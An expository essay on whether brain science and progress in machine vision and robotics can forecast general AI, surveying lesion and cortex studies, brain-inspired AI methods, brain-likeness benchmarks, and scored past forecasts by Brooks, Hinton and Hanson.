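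Lesion studies make it likely that fluid intelligence needs the frontal lobe, but they don't show that the frontal lobe supplies it by itself. Cutting a lamp's cable puts out the light, but the cable can't produce light on its own. The forecast also depends on general intelligence emerging when an equivalent of the frontal lobe is added to a machine that sees and moves, which no study of patients can test.

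### Networks that extend beyond the frontal lobe

The neuroscientist John Duncan proposes a different source of fluid intelligence, which he calls the multiple-demand network. Brain scans show that many kinds of difficult tasks activate much the same regions, and these make up the network. Some are in the frontal lobe, but another lies along a groove in the parietal lobe, further back. Duncan thinks the network breaks a task into steps and assembles the information needed for each one. In monkeys, neurons in corresponding regions change what they respond to as the task changes, as this kind of work would require.

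Brain scans can show that a region is active during a task without showing that the task depends on it. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* cites stronger evidence from patients, in whom damage to the network's frontal and parietal regions was associated with poor fluid reasoning.

In 2007, the psychologists Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 brain-imaging studies of intelligence and reasoning and proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory, which links intelligence to a still wider set of brain areas. According to the theory, areas at the back and sides of the brain first process what a person sees and hears. Parietal areas then build this into more abstract descriptions, frontal areas test possible solutions, and the anterior cingulate cortex helps select a response. The theory also gives an important role to the white matter that connects these areas.

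The large lesion studies found poor Raven's scores only after frontal damage, which is hard to reconcile with either account. One possible explanation is that they grouped parietal patients with people whose damage was elsewhere at the back of the brain. If only the parietal patients had trouble, the group's average might not show it. Another is that the parietal regions help with reasoning, but other regions can compensate when the parietal damage is on only one side.

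Regions outside the cortex may also matter for intelligence. *Causally Mapping the Cerebellum in Children and Young Adults* (2025) studied patients with cerebellar tumours and found that damage in several parts of the cerebellum was associated with lower overall IQ and lower fluid reasoning. These patients were young, so early damage might have disrupted learning elsewhere in the brain. Still, forecasters who assume that the cerebellum only controls movement, and that robots therefore already have its equivalent, need to account for this result.

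If the network accounts are right, they most weaken the practice of checking off brain regions as AI reproduces their functions. In Jung and Haier's theory, perception is part of how intelligence works, so a program that labels pictures accurately may still fail to do what the visual areas do when a person reasons. The accounts are more compatible with the looser claim that machines lack a way of organising the abilities they already have. That claim leaves open where the organising happens, and adding it might require changes throughout the system instead of one new component.

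### Whether the cortex repeats one circuit

The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle found in the 1950s that neurons stacked vertically in a cat's cortex tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. He called these stacks columns. In 1978 he proposed that columns throughout the cortex carry out the same basic operation, and that areas do different jobs mainly because they have different connections. The visual cortex, for example, would process sight because it receives signals from the eyes.

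Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT tested what would happen if the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes. In newborn ferrets, they removed the usual targets of fibres from the eyes on one side of the brain. They also cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex. Many neurons there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. These neurons formed a map of the angles, but it was less orderly than a normal one.

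The team also tested whether the ferrets could see with this cortex. They trained ferrets with one rewired hemisphere to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. During training, they showed the lights only to the normal hemisphere. When they showed lights to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets generally went to the spout for light. Their vision on that side was less sharp than normal.

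These experiments are good evidence that input shapes what cortex learns to do, and they support the argument that the abilities machines still lack resemble those they already have. But hearing and sight are both senses, so the experiments don't show that auditory cortex can learn to plan. The researchers also rewired the ferrets before their brains had matured. The ferrets' untidy map and weaker eyesight suggest that auditory cortex can't fully replace visual cortex.

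Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in *Science* in 2014 that there was little evidence that a single repeated circuit could explain everything the cortex does, especially language and abstract thought. They suggested that the cortex may instead combine many kinds of elementary computation, which they compared to the basic instructions of a microprocessor. Recognising an object might use different computations from holding a fact in memory or sending information to the right place. If so, engineers could have found the computations needed for vision while knowing little about those needed for planning.

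Anatomy gives their argument some support. The prefrontal cortex has a layer of small, densely packed neurons that the movement areas behind it mostly lack, which is one way anatomists tell them apart. Semendeferi and colleagues (2011) found in *Spatial organization of neurons in the frontal pole* that neurons at the very front of the human brain are arranged differently from those in the primary areas for touch and vision. Donahue and colleagues cite evidence that prefrontal neurons in primates have more elaborate branches than neurons in the early visual areas. These differences don't refute Mountcastle, because the same circuit could come in versions with more connections or wider spacing, but they make it harder to assume that the circuits compute the same thing.

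The human prefrontal cortex also takes longer to mature than that of chimpanzees and macaques. Smaers and colleagues cite evidence that the activity of synapse-related genes there peaks about five years after birth in humans, compared with a few months in the other two species. Much of the region's ability may depend on what happens during those years. If so, its adult anatomy would be an incomplete guide for an engineer, whether or not the circuit is the same throughout the cortex.

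A uniform cortex would support the forecast only if machine vision worked somewhat like the cortex. A forecaster also has to choose between two arguments, because greater similarity between the visual and prefrontal cortex might make success in vision better evidence about planning, but would weaken the case that machines lack a special frontal part.

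## Whether resemblance to the brain makes AI better

A network can match people at recognising cups without working like the human visual cortex, and researchers can now measure how alike the two are. What the measurements mean for AI depends on why anyone wants a machine to resemble a brain. People who use the brain as a guide may have any of these claims in mind:

- Brains prove that general intelligence is possible.
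- Brains suggest useful parts for machines.
- The more a machine resembles a brain, the closer it is to general intelligence.

A forecaster who checks off brain regions has to assume that AI gets better as it becomes more like the brain. But the evidence people usually offer is a list of ideas that AI took from neuroscience, which supports only the claim that some parts of the brain's design are useful.

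Hardly anyone disputes that brains prove intelligence is possible. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran and two colleagues call the human brain "the only existing proof" of this. All four worked at DeepMind, which Hassabis co-founded. They argue that the range of possible designs is vast and probably very few work, so engineers should look closely at the one known to work. That is sensible advice about where to start, but it doesn't show that other designs fail or how long the search will take.

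### What AI took from neuroscience

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex. Cells they called simple responded to an edge at a particular angle in one place, while cells they called complex responded to such an edge anywhere within a small area. Convolutional networks imitate both kinds of cell. The network slides a small filter, a grid of learned numbers, across the picture and records how well each place matches it. It then keeps only the strongest match in each neighbourhood, so it still detects the rim of a cup if the cup moves slightly. Later layers do the same with the results of earlier ones, and can combine rims and handles into cups.

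Convolutional networks imitate the visual cortex only loosely. A network applies the same filters across the whole picture, whereas the cortex has separate cells for each part of the visual field. The network also learns by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Neuroscientists long doubted that brains could do this, although some have since proposed ways brains might approximate it.

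A convolutional network won the 2012 ImageNet competition, nearly halving the error rate. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton credit that win mainly to more than a million labelled pictures and the efficient use of several graphics chips. The network also used units that output nothing until their input passes a threshold, an idea neuroscientists had proposed long before. Engineers were surprised that these units made deep networks much easier to train.

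DeepMind borrowed from theories of the hippocampus for DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games at an expert level. In those theories, the hippocampus stores an experience quickly and replays it during rest or sleep, while the cortex learns from it gradually. DQN likewise stores some of its moves and their results and learns from them later. Without replay, it would learn from long runs of nearly identical moments, and each new run could overwrite what it had learned. Hassabis and colleagues suggest that one might think of this store as "a very primitive hippocampus". Karpathy saw no obvious counterpart to the hippocampus in today's language models, so experts can disagree about this region too, depending on how crude a counterpart they accept.

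Temporal-difference learning, a method for predicting rewards, took ideas from psychology and later gave some back to neuroscience. The program doesn't wait for a reward before correcting its predictions. It compares each prediction with the next one:

error = reward just received + new prediction − previous prediction

Suppose a robot earns points only for putting a cup in the sink. In the hall it expects 5 points. It carries the cup into the kitchen, where it expects 8. It has received nothing yet, but the error is 0 + 8 − 5 = 3, so it raises its estimate for being in the hall with a cup. (Most versions also count later rewards for slightly less.)

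Temporal-difference learning grew out of research on how animals learn. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food will also learn to respond to a bell that predicts the light, even if food has never directly followed the bell. Engineers turned this idea into mathematics exact enough for neuroscientists to compare with their recordings. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that the firing of certain dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain closely resembles the prediction errors in the formula. Programs that play backgammon and Go use related methods.

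### The transformer

The transformer came from work on machine translation. Its central operation is attention. From each word's list of numbers, the network calculates three more lists: a query, a key and a value. Suppose the network is translating "the red cup" into French and is about to produce "tasse", the word for cup:

1. The network compares the query for the current position with the key of each English word, by multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results.
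2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. "Cup" might get 0.8, "red" 0.15 and "the" 0.05.
3. It adds the values together in those proportions, so the result mostly reflects "cup".

The French noun comes before its adjective, but this doesn't matter because the weights depend on how well the lists match, not just on word order. A transformer repeats this operation in many layers, usually with several sets of queries, keys and values at once.

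Hassabis and colleagues count attention among the ideas that neuroscience inspired. Primates look at one part of a scene after another, and engineers built programs that sample pictures in a similar way. Researchers later applied attention to the contents of a network's memory, which helped with translation. But a transformer weighs all the words at once instead of moving from one to the next. If McDermott had given the operation a meaningless name such as G0036, few people would have recognised it as something primates do. The word and some of the early experiments may have come from neuroscience, but the design that language models use didn't.

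The history therefore supports the claim that studying brains can suggest useful parts for AI systems, but less strongly than a list of borrowings implies. The successes are easy to list, but nobody has counted the ideas that engineers took from neuroscience and abandoned, so we can't tell whether an idea from the brain is more likely to work than one from anywhere else.

### The case for brain guidance

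Hassabis and colleagues think neuroscience can help AI by suggesting new methods and by supporting existing ones. If engineers have a method that almost works and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, the engineers have a reason to persist with it. The paper recommends studying the brain's methods and general organisation rather than copying its circuits in detail. It also admits that neuroscience has rarely provided complete solutions and has more often raised useful questions and given engineers a first lead.

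One such lead concerned forgetting. A neural network that learns a second task tends to overwrite what it learned for the first. In animals, some of the connections that learning strengthens become harder to change, and undoing that strengthening makes the animal forget. DeepMind imitated this by slowing learning in the connections that mattered most for earlier tasks, which let one network learn several tasks without growing larger.

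In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) made the more ambitious proposal that brains learn much as neural networks do, by reducing a cost function, which is a formula that scores how badly the network is doing. They suggested that the brain uses different cost functions in different areas and at different ages. A baby's brain might first learn to notice any two dots above a line, a crude test for a face, and then use the faces it finds to learn about expressions. Specialised structures for jobs such as memory would make this learning more efficient.

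If Marblestone and colleagues are right, engineers may have been looking for the wrong thing, because a map of brain regions shows where activity happens but not what each region optimises or when. They concede that many major advances in neural networks came from the mathematics of optimisation and had little obvious connection to neuroscience.

Zador (2019), the neuroscientist who later helped propose the embodied Turing test, argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that AI researchers overrate learning. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind their biological parents dug. Zador concluded that much animal behaviour comes from wiring present at birth.

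Erdil's figures showed that a genome is far too small to list that wiring, so it must contain compact rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it helps animals, because rules that compact have to be general. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) have since restated the idea for artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, so that researchers can test it quantitatively.

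Zador's argument also implies that children learn quickly partly because evolution has already given their brains useful structure. Training a network from scratch has to replace both evolution and childhood, so needing more data than a child doesn't prove that the network's learning method is bad. But by the same reasoning, engineers can pretrain a large network once and reuse it for later tasks, as with V-JEPA 2, instead of giving it brain-like wiring.

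### The case against

The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a very different conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argued that methods which make use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He gave these examples:

- In chess, many researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search.
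- In Go, researchers made the same effort, and search combined with learning from self-play made most of it irrelevant.
- In speech recognition, some entrants to a 1970s competition used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did far more computation won.
- In computer vision, researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks replaced those methods.

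Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building knowledge into AI systems because it always helps in the short term and is satisfying to do. He argues that this knowledge later stops helping and may get in the way, and concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

Sutton's argument is a strong objection to designs based on introspection, such as a planner whose parts copy the steps people believe they follow. It is less clearly an objection to neuroscience, since Hubel and Wiesel recorded from cells rather than relying on people's accounts of how they see. Sutton also acknowledges that the winning vision networks kept convolution, which came partly from those recordings, and he helped develop temporal-difference learning. He wants engineers to build in general methods for learning and search, and the brain might be a good place to find them.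 His argument counts most against copying the finished contents of a mind, which he considers too complex to write down.

His history has the same weakness as the list of borrowings, because he chose the cases. Most of the cases also come from fields where researchers could get plenty of data or generate it through self-play. Researchers don't yet have that much data for a robot that handles wet glasses, so built-in structure may stay useful for longer in robotics than it did in chess.

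Another objection is that brains and computers work under different limits, so some features of the brain may solve problems that engineers don't have. Yudkowsky's comparison of slow neurons with fast chips is one example, and Zador's account of evolution is another. An animal has to feed itself and escape predators soon after birth, so evolution favours animals that start life nearly competent. A company can train a robot's network for months before anyone uses it, then copy all the learned numbers into a million robots without having to fit them into a genome.

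Hardware also affects which designs succeed. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), three vision researchers note that transformers suit the parallel processing of graphics chips, while many attempts to imitate the brain's feedback connections run poorly on them. A design might work very well in living tissue and still perform worse in AI than a less brain-like one that engineers can train on a thousand times as much data.

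Zador anticipated the usual comparison with aeroplanes and birds, and replied that an aeroplane can't dive into water to catch a fish or swoop silently onto a mouse. He argued that what people call general intelligence is a very particular set of human abilities, and that only a machine with a structure similar to a brain's could match them.

In 2019, Zador wrote that neural networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and he doubted that larger versions of the same methods would reach even the intelligence of a mouse. Much larger transformers now write essays and solve research-level mathematics problems, which counts against that part of his argument. His examples of physical skill, such as loading a dishwasher, have held up better. He could reply that a transformer is a network of simple units with adjustable connections, and so follows the brain in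 the way that matters. But if such a loose resemblance is enough, his argument gives engineers no reason to copy more of the brain.

### Comparing networks with the visual cortex

To find out whether better machines become more brain-like, researchers need a measure of likeness. The usual one compares a vision network to the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area that helps them recognise objects:

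1. Researchers show a monkey a set of pictures and record how strongly each neuron responds.
2. They show the same pictures to the network and record the output of its units.
3. Using most of the pictures, they find the weighted sum of the units' outputs that best matches each neuron.
4. They use these sums to predict the neurons' responses to the remaining pictures. The better the predictions, the higher the network's score.

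In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and others used this method to show that networks trained only to recognise objects had units that predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex well. According to Linsley and colleagues, such a network even did better than one trained to predict that activity. Over the next few years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict the neurons' activity more accurately.

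This was the best evidence available for treating resemblance to the brain as a measure of progress. If the two kinds of accuracy always rose together, engineers who improved their systems' test scores would also be making those systems more like the visual cortex, whether they meant to or not.

Later results did not follow this pattern. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, tested 135 networks against recordings from two monkeys. The networks that did best on ImageNet tended to be worse at predicting the neurons' activity. Maps of that activity showed that the monkeys' neurons responded strongly to faces and other objects, while the best-matching units in a highly accurate network often responded to the background. This difference may explain the worse predictions.

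The recordings covered only 95 neurons, in regions the researchers had located by their response to faces, and each monkey saw just 14 pictures. But the team found the same trend in three larger public datasets, and the 2025 paper extended the finding to hundreds of networks. The networks' likeness to the monkey cortex rose until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, then fell. At the peak, they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. About 30 per cent of the networks recognised objects as well as people do. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognised objects better than people do, was no more like the cortex than a network from 2019.

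The networks in the other studies differed in many ways at once. For a more controlled test, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, systematically varying their size, design and data. Likeness to neurons levelled off at about 0.48 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while likeness to primates' behaviour, meaning which objects they confuse with which, kept improving. Both groups of researchers therefore found that better recognition eventually stops bringing better prediction of neurons, though they disagree about whether that prediction then gets worse or merely stops improving.

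Gokce and Schrimpf's results also fit Sutton's account. Networks with more brain-like structure, such as convolution or feedback connections, matched the brain better when they had little training data, but the other designs caught up with more data. The study measured the networks' likeness to the brain rather than their usefulness, but the early advantage faded in the same way.

### Evidence on the other side

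Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about scale in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They compared versions of Meta's DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, with brain recordings from people looking at pictures. Larger versions matched the recordings better, as did versions trained on ordinary photographs instead of satellite images or pictures of cells.

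Size had a small effect, with the average correlation with brain activity rising from 0.096 to 0.107 as the network grew about fiftyfold. The study also used scans of people, in which each measurement combines the activity of many neurons, so a network could match the scans better while matching individual neurons worse. It compared sizes within one family of networks, so it provides little evidence about whether the most accurate networks of different designs are becoming more brain-like.

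One of its findings is that DINOv3 came to match the brain areas that first process what the eyes see early in training, and parts of the prefrontal cortex after much more training. A forecaster who is waiting for AI to develop something like a frontal lobe can't take the later match as evidence that the network can plan, because the people in the scanner were only looking at pictures and judging whether they had seen them before. The prefrontal cortex evidently carries information about what a person sees, and a vision network can learn some of the same information.

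Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist, and his colleagues object to judging a network's likeness to the brain by how well it predicts neural responses. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers and Malhotra, 2023), they argue that a model of human vision should first explain what psychologists know about how people see, and that deep networks explain almost none of it. A network may match human accuracy with a strategy unlike any that people use. For example, if a network recognises cows by the grass around them, and every cow in the test photographs stands on grass, its units would predict the responses of neurons that detect cows. The network would get a high likeness score even though it was detecting grass.

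In their commentary *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms* (2023), Linsley and Serre agreed that networks often use different strategies from people, and added that the problem grows as networks become larger and more accurate. They blamed the training rather than neural networks themselves. In their reply to the commentaries, Bowers and Blything accepted that deep networks will have an important role in modelling human vision. The dispute is therefore mostly about what current networks explain and how researchers should test them.

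High scores may also be too easy to achieve. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) compared networks trained on different tasks, including estimating objects' spatial properties instead of naming them. Once trained on about a million pictures, the networks matched the monkey brain about equally well. A high score therefore can't show which of those tasks the visual cortex performs, let alone that the network performs it the same way.

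### Grid cells and the choice of settings

Other research compares individual neurons with individual units in artificial networks. Rats and other mammals have neurons called grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when the animal reaches any of the points in a regular triangular grid across the floor, and together the cells help the animal track its location. Several teams trained networks on navigation and found units with similar patterns. This suggested that brains and machines arrive at the same solution because the problem requires it.

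Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged that interpretation in their 2022 paper *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They found that the grid-like units depended on particular settings the researchers had chosen and did not arise from learning to navigate alone.

Other work shows how much such choices can matter. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the most important settings in one navigation network were the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, and a cap on the size of the learning signal. Units with square patterns began to appear at a high learning rate and became widespread when the researchers also removed the cap. They took this as a sign that grids are an efficient way to represent space. But a rat's grid is triangular, and the square patterns depended on training settings that don't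 change the navigation task.

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports more mixed results. Grid-like units appeared every time the researchers restarted training from a different random state. Yet one change to the design cut their number from 58 to 3, and another removed them completely. The count also depended on the threshold for what qualifies as a grid, and with a looser threshold the researchers found 542. Place cells, which fire in one particular place, were more robust and appeared in nearly all the settings the researchers tried.

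If researchers adjust a network until it shows a pattern they already know from the brain, the pattern is weak evidence that brains and machines converge. The evidence would be stronger if they had fixed the settings beforehand, or if most reasonable settings gave the same result, as they nearly did for place cells. A forecaster who finds a part of a robot that behaves like a brain region should likewise ask how many other designs would have done the job without it.

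### Using likeness to forecast

The results from vision count heavily against using likeness to the brain as a measure of progress. Networks reached human accuracy at recognising objects while predicting only about half of the variation in the activity of the neurons they supposedly resemble, and some then improved further while becoming less like the brain. An engineer who judged progress by likeness to the brain would have concluded that machine vision had stalled or gone backwards. A forecaster who took human-level accuracy as evidence that the visual cortex had been replicated would also have been wrong, because a network can match what a brain region achieves without copying the region.

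Resemblance to the brain might still matter for abilities that accuracy tests don't measure. Linsley and colleagues used an online game to identify which parts of a picture people consider important, then trained some networks to rely on those parts. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any others in the 2023 study. The training also made the networks respond more like people to deliberately altered pictures, and it didn't make them worse at recognising objects.

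Researchers could test whether resemblance to the brain helps by building pairs of robots with equally accurate vision networks, one more human-like than the other, and comparing how well they learn to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. If the more human-like network helped, forecasters could learn something from likeness that they couldn't learn from accuracy. To forecast general intelligence, they would also need evidence of a benefit for planning or mathematics, which would be more surprising.

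## How forecasts from vision and robotics have turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast of general intelligence against the event. But since the 1950s people have also used progress in machine vision and robotics to make narrower forecasts, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. Sceptics have made forecasts from the same evidence, and these should be scored by the same rules.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), ten technologists, including Rodney Brooks and Robin Hanson, answered questions about the future of AI. Brooks published a longer list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every New Year's Day since, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). Hanson had made a forecast in 2012, in *AI Progress Estimate*, after asking researchers how far their fields had come.

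| Forecast | Progress it drew on | Date given | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press report on the perceptron, 1958: a computer that would walk, talk, see, write and be conscious | A program that learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right | About a year for the first machine, none for the rest | The machine worked, but only sorted simple patterns |
| Vicarious, 2014: software that thinks like a person, starting with vision | A program that read distorted letters | None | The company turned to industrial robots, and an Alphabet company bought it in 2022 |
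| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: neural networks will do better than radiologists | Networks that recognised images | Five years, perhaps ten | Missed as a forecast about jobs, partly right about reading some kinds of scan |
| Car and technology executives, 2017: twenty promises about self-driving cars | Prototype cars | 2025 or earlier for 18 of them | None of the 18 met by January 2026, by Brooks's count |
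| Brooks, 2018: a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and destination in a major US city | His experience of how slowly new technology spreads | No earlier than 2032 | Disputed: Waymo's service looks like this, but people help the cars remotely |
| Hanson, 2012: AI with human-level abilities | Researchers' estimates of progress over 20 years | At least a century away | Open, but language has advanced far faster than the estimates implied |
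| Brooks in IEEE Spectrum, 2017: machines as intelligent and conscious as people | None stated | "Well over 100 years" | Open |

Moravec's lizard-like robots, at least sixteen years late, would add another miss on the optimists' side.

### From pictures to everything else

The perceptron was an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which funded his work, expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. The report was based on a demonstration in which a simulated perceptron took fifty attempts to learn which side of a card was marked.

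The report looks less foolish now than it did for most of the years since. Brooks points out that today's networks still consist largely of units like those engineers had developed by 1960. Such networks now recognise pictures, write and help robots walk. The press had picked a promising kind of machine, but it was about sixty years too early for several of the abilities, and the results with the cards gave no basis for estimating the delay.

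Vicarious came closer to forecasting general intelligence from progress in perception. The company planned to reproduce the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, in software, starting with vision. In 2013 it announced a program that could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. Its co-founder Scott Phoenix told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2014 that the goal was a computer that thinks like a person but doesn't have to eat or sleep. Vicarious later made software for industrial robots, and Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought it in 2022. The plan had no date, so it can't be called late, but the programs that have since come closest to thinking like a person learned mainly from text and did not grow out of Vicarious's work on vision.

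Hinton's forecast was much narrower. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Networks have since matched specialists at finding certain problems in certain kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. In 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

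Even if networks had all read scans perfectly by 2021, that would not have justified Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, who also decide which scan a patient needs, compare the result with the patient's history and discuss it with other doctors. Hinton overestimated how much of the job consists of reading scans, even though forecasting from one visual task to a whole occupation is a much shorter step than forecasting from vision to general intelligence.

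### Self-driving cars

Driving consists mostly of perception and control, so the executives who made promises about self-driving cars in 2017 only had to judge how soon progress in those fields would be good enough for the road. They didn't have to infer progress in one ability from progress in another. Even so, according to Brooks, the companies hadn't fulfilled any of the eighteen promises due by the end of 2025, and some were seven years overdue.

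Brooks's verdict depends on what counts as self-driving. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, carried passengers in five US cities by the end of 2025. One estimate from that August put its fleet at 800 cars in San Francisco and about 1,800 in total. A year earlier, Brooks had admitted that the San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. But he doesn't count it, because the cars need human help when they get stuck. The companies don't publish how often this happens, though Brooks reports that it is believed to be every few miles.

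Brooks has evidence that help from remote staff matters. On 20 December 2025 a power cut left many of San Francisco's traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 of these junctions, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe. The requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked busy streets. Brooks had seen a smaller version of the problem in November, when a Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a lorry unloading outside his house. A pallet was sticking out over the road, and he stopped the car each time by walking towards it. He thinks a remote worker eventually told it to turn round.

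The executives had promised cars that needed no such help, so Brooks can fairly hold them to that standard. But the strict definition also favors him, because under it their promises failed and his own forecast could still come true. If the test is whether a passenger can order a car with nobody at the wheel and ride across the city, his date was about eight years too late, while promises of such a car for around 2020 were several years too early. Both errors are much smaller than those in the 1958 report, probably because prototypes were already driving on public roads and everyone could see much of the remaining work.

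### Brooks's scorecard and his longer forecasts

Brooks concludes that his 2018 predictions have held up well and that, if anything, he was a little too optimistic. Most of them have the form "no earlier than", which makes them hard to get wrong. One said that before 2024 no public road would have a lane where driverless cars travel close together at high speed. On 1 January 2024 he marked it as settled, since nobody had opened such a lane. But nobody was planning one, and the prediction would have been just as correct if he had written 2020. Such a forecast is impressive only if many informed people expected the event sooner, as they did with driverless taxis.

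To his credit, Brooks sometimes criticises his own predictions even when they are correct as worded. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027. Their share was under 8.5 per cent over the first three quarters of 2025, so he will almost certainly be right, but he calls himself "an extreme optimist" for having thought 2027 possible.

It would be better if someone other than Brooks scored his predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes how volunteers assessed predictions by Ray Kurzweil, a well-known optimist. The predictions turned out to be surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Brooks may be a fairer judge of his own predictions, and he publishes their original wording alongside his comments so that readers can check.

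The scorecard also tests a different skill from the one needed to forecast general intelligence. Brooks says he was predicting how fast research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move, and how fast changes spread through the economy. He warns that people often confuse these speeds. His correct predictions about how slowly taxi companies would expand are good evidence that he understands deployment, but not much evidence about when a machine will be able to reason.

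Brooks's record on research is less clear. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper had already appeared. Large language models fit this well, since the paper that introduced the transformer came out in 2017. Brooks admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea that the big thing would be language models. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported his warning in January 2024 that another AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse, might be "just around the corner". No winter had come by the end of 2025, when Brooks himself quoted a news story about billions of dollars going into humanoid robots. He had said only that there "may" be one, so the warning can't be counted as wrong, but it would have badly misled readers who acted on it.

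Brooks's forecast of "well over 100 years" is even harder to score. IEEE Spectrum had asked when computers would be as capable as the brain, but Brooks answered about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and added that these might take many hundreds of years. He said a machine as intelligent and conscious as a dog might take 50 to 100. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so he could defend his forecast even if machines could do all human mental work by 2040. In the same article, the psychologist Gary Marcus gave 20 to 50 years for machines that read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Kurzweil gave the only one of these dates that falls within this decade, expecting computers to overtake people by 2029 in the areas where people were still ahead.

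Brooks later explained his pessimism by comparing AI to flight in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. In his analogy, researchers began with balloons and gliders, deep learning gave them powered aircraft, and reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon. He argues that better aeroplanes will never get there, because the trip needs a rocket, which works on different principles. He adds that nobody knows how strong the planet's gravity is, so perhaps no rocket would be enough.

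The comparison helps explain how a technology can be extremely valuable without leading to general intelligence, but it is no better than the optimists' analogies as a basis for predicting a date. Brooks acknowledges that he started with the belief and then looked for an analogy to fit it. People landed on the Moon 66 years after the first powered flight, and he dates AI's equivalent of that flight to about 2010, so the analogy implies human-level AI around 2076, rather than the "well over 100 years" he predicts. He could reply that AI's equivalent of gravity may be much stronger than the Earth's, but then the analogy leaves the date open and his estimate must rest on something else.

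Some of the newer forecasts about robots should be easier to check. Brooks quotes the head of a humanoid robot company who expects humanoid robots to be in 10 per cent of US households by 2030, which can be checked by counting. Brooks's own prediction, that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", is harder to check because he has already said that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. It would be a much better forecast if it listed household tasks with success rates.

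### Hanson's survey of progress

Hanson worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993. When he returned to an AI conference in 2012, he guessed that his own area, the use of probability in AI, had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, and he had noticed no acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked specialists he met elsewhere for the same kind of estimate. He asked them to judge each field as people had understood it twenty years earlier, so that they would not judge only the parts that had since done well.

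If 5 per cent of the distance takes 20 years, all of it takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years. Twenty of those have passed, so the forecast is 380 more years. If the figure is 10 per cent, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years, which leaves 180. The table applies this calculation to some of the answers listed in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) by AI Impacts, a research group best known for its own surveys of AI researchers.

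| Subfield and year of answer | Distance covered in 20 years | Speed of progress | Years left at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 2013 | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Language, 2016 | 10% | Accelerating | 180 |
| Knowledge representation, 2012 | 10% | Steady | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning, 2012 | 5% | Steady | 380 |
| Robotics, 2016 | 5% | Accelerating | 380 |
| Early vision in humans, 2014 | 5% | Slowing | 380 |
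| Robot grasping, 2014 | Under 1% | Accelerating | Over 1,980 |

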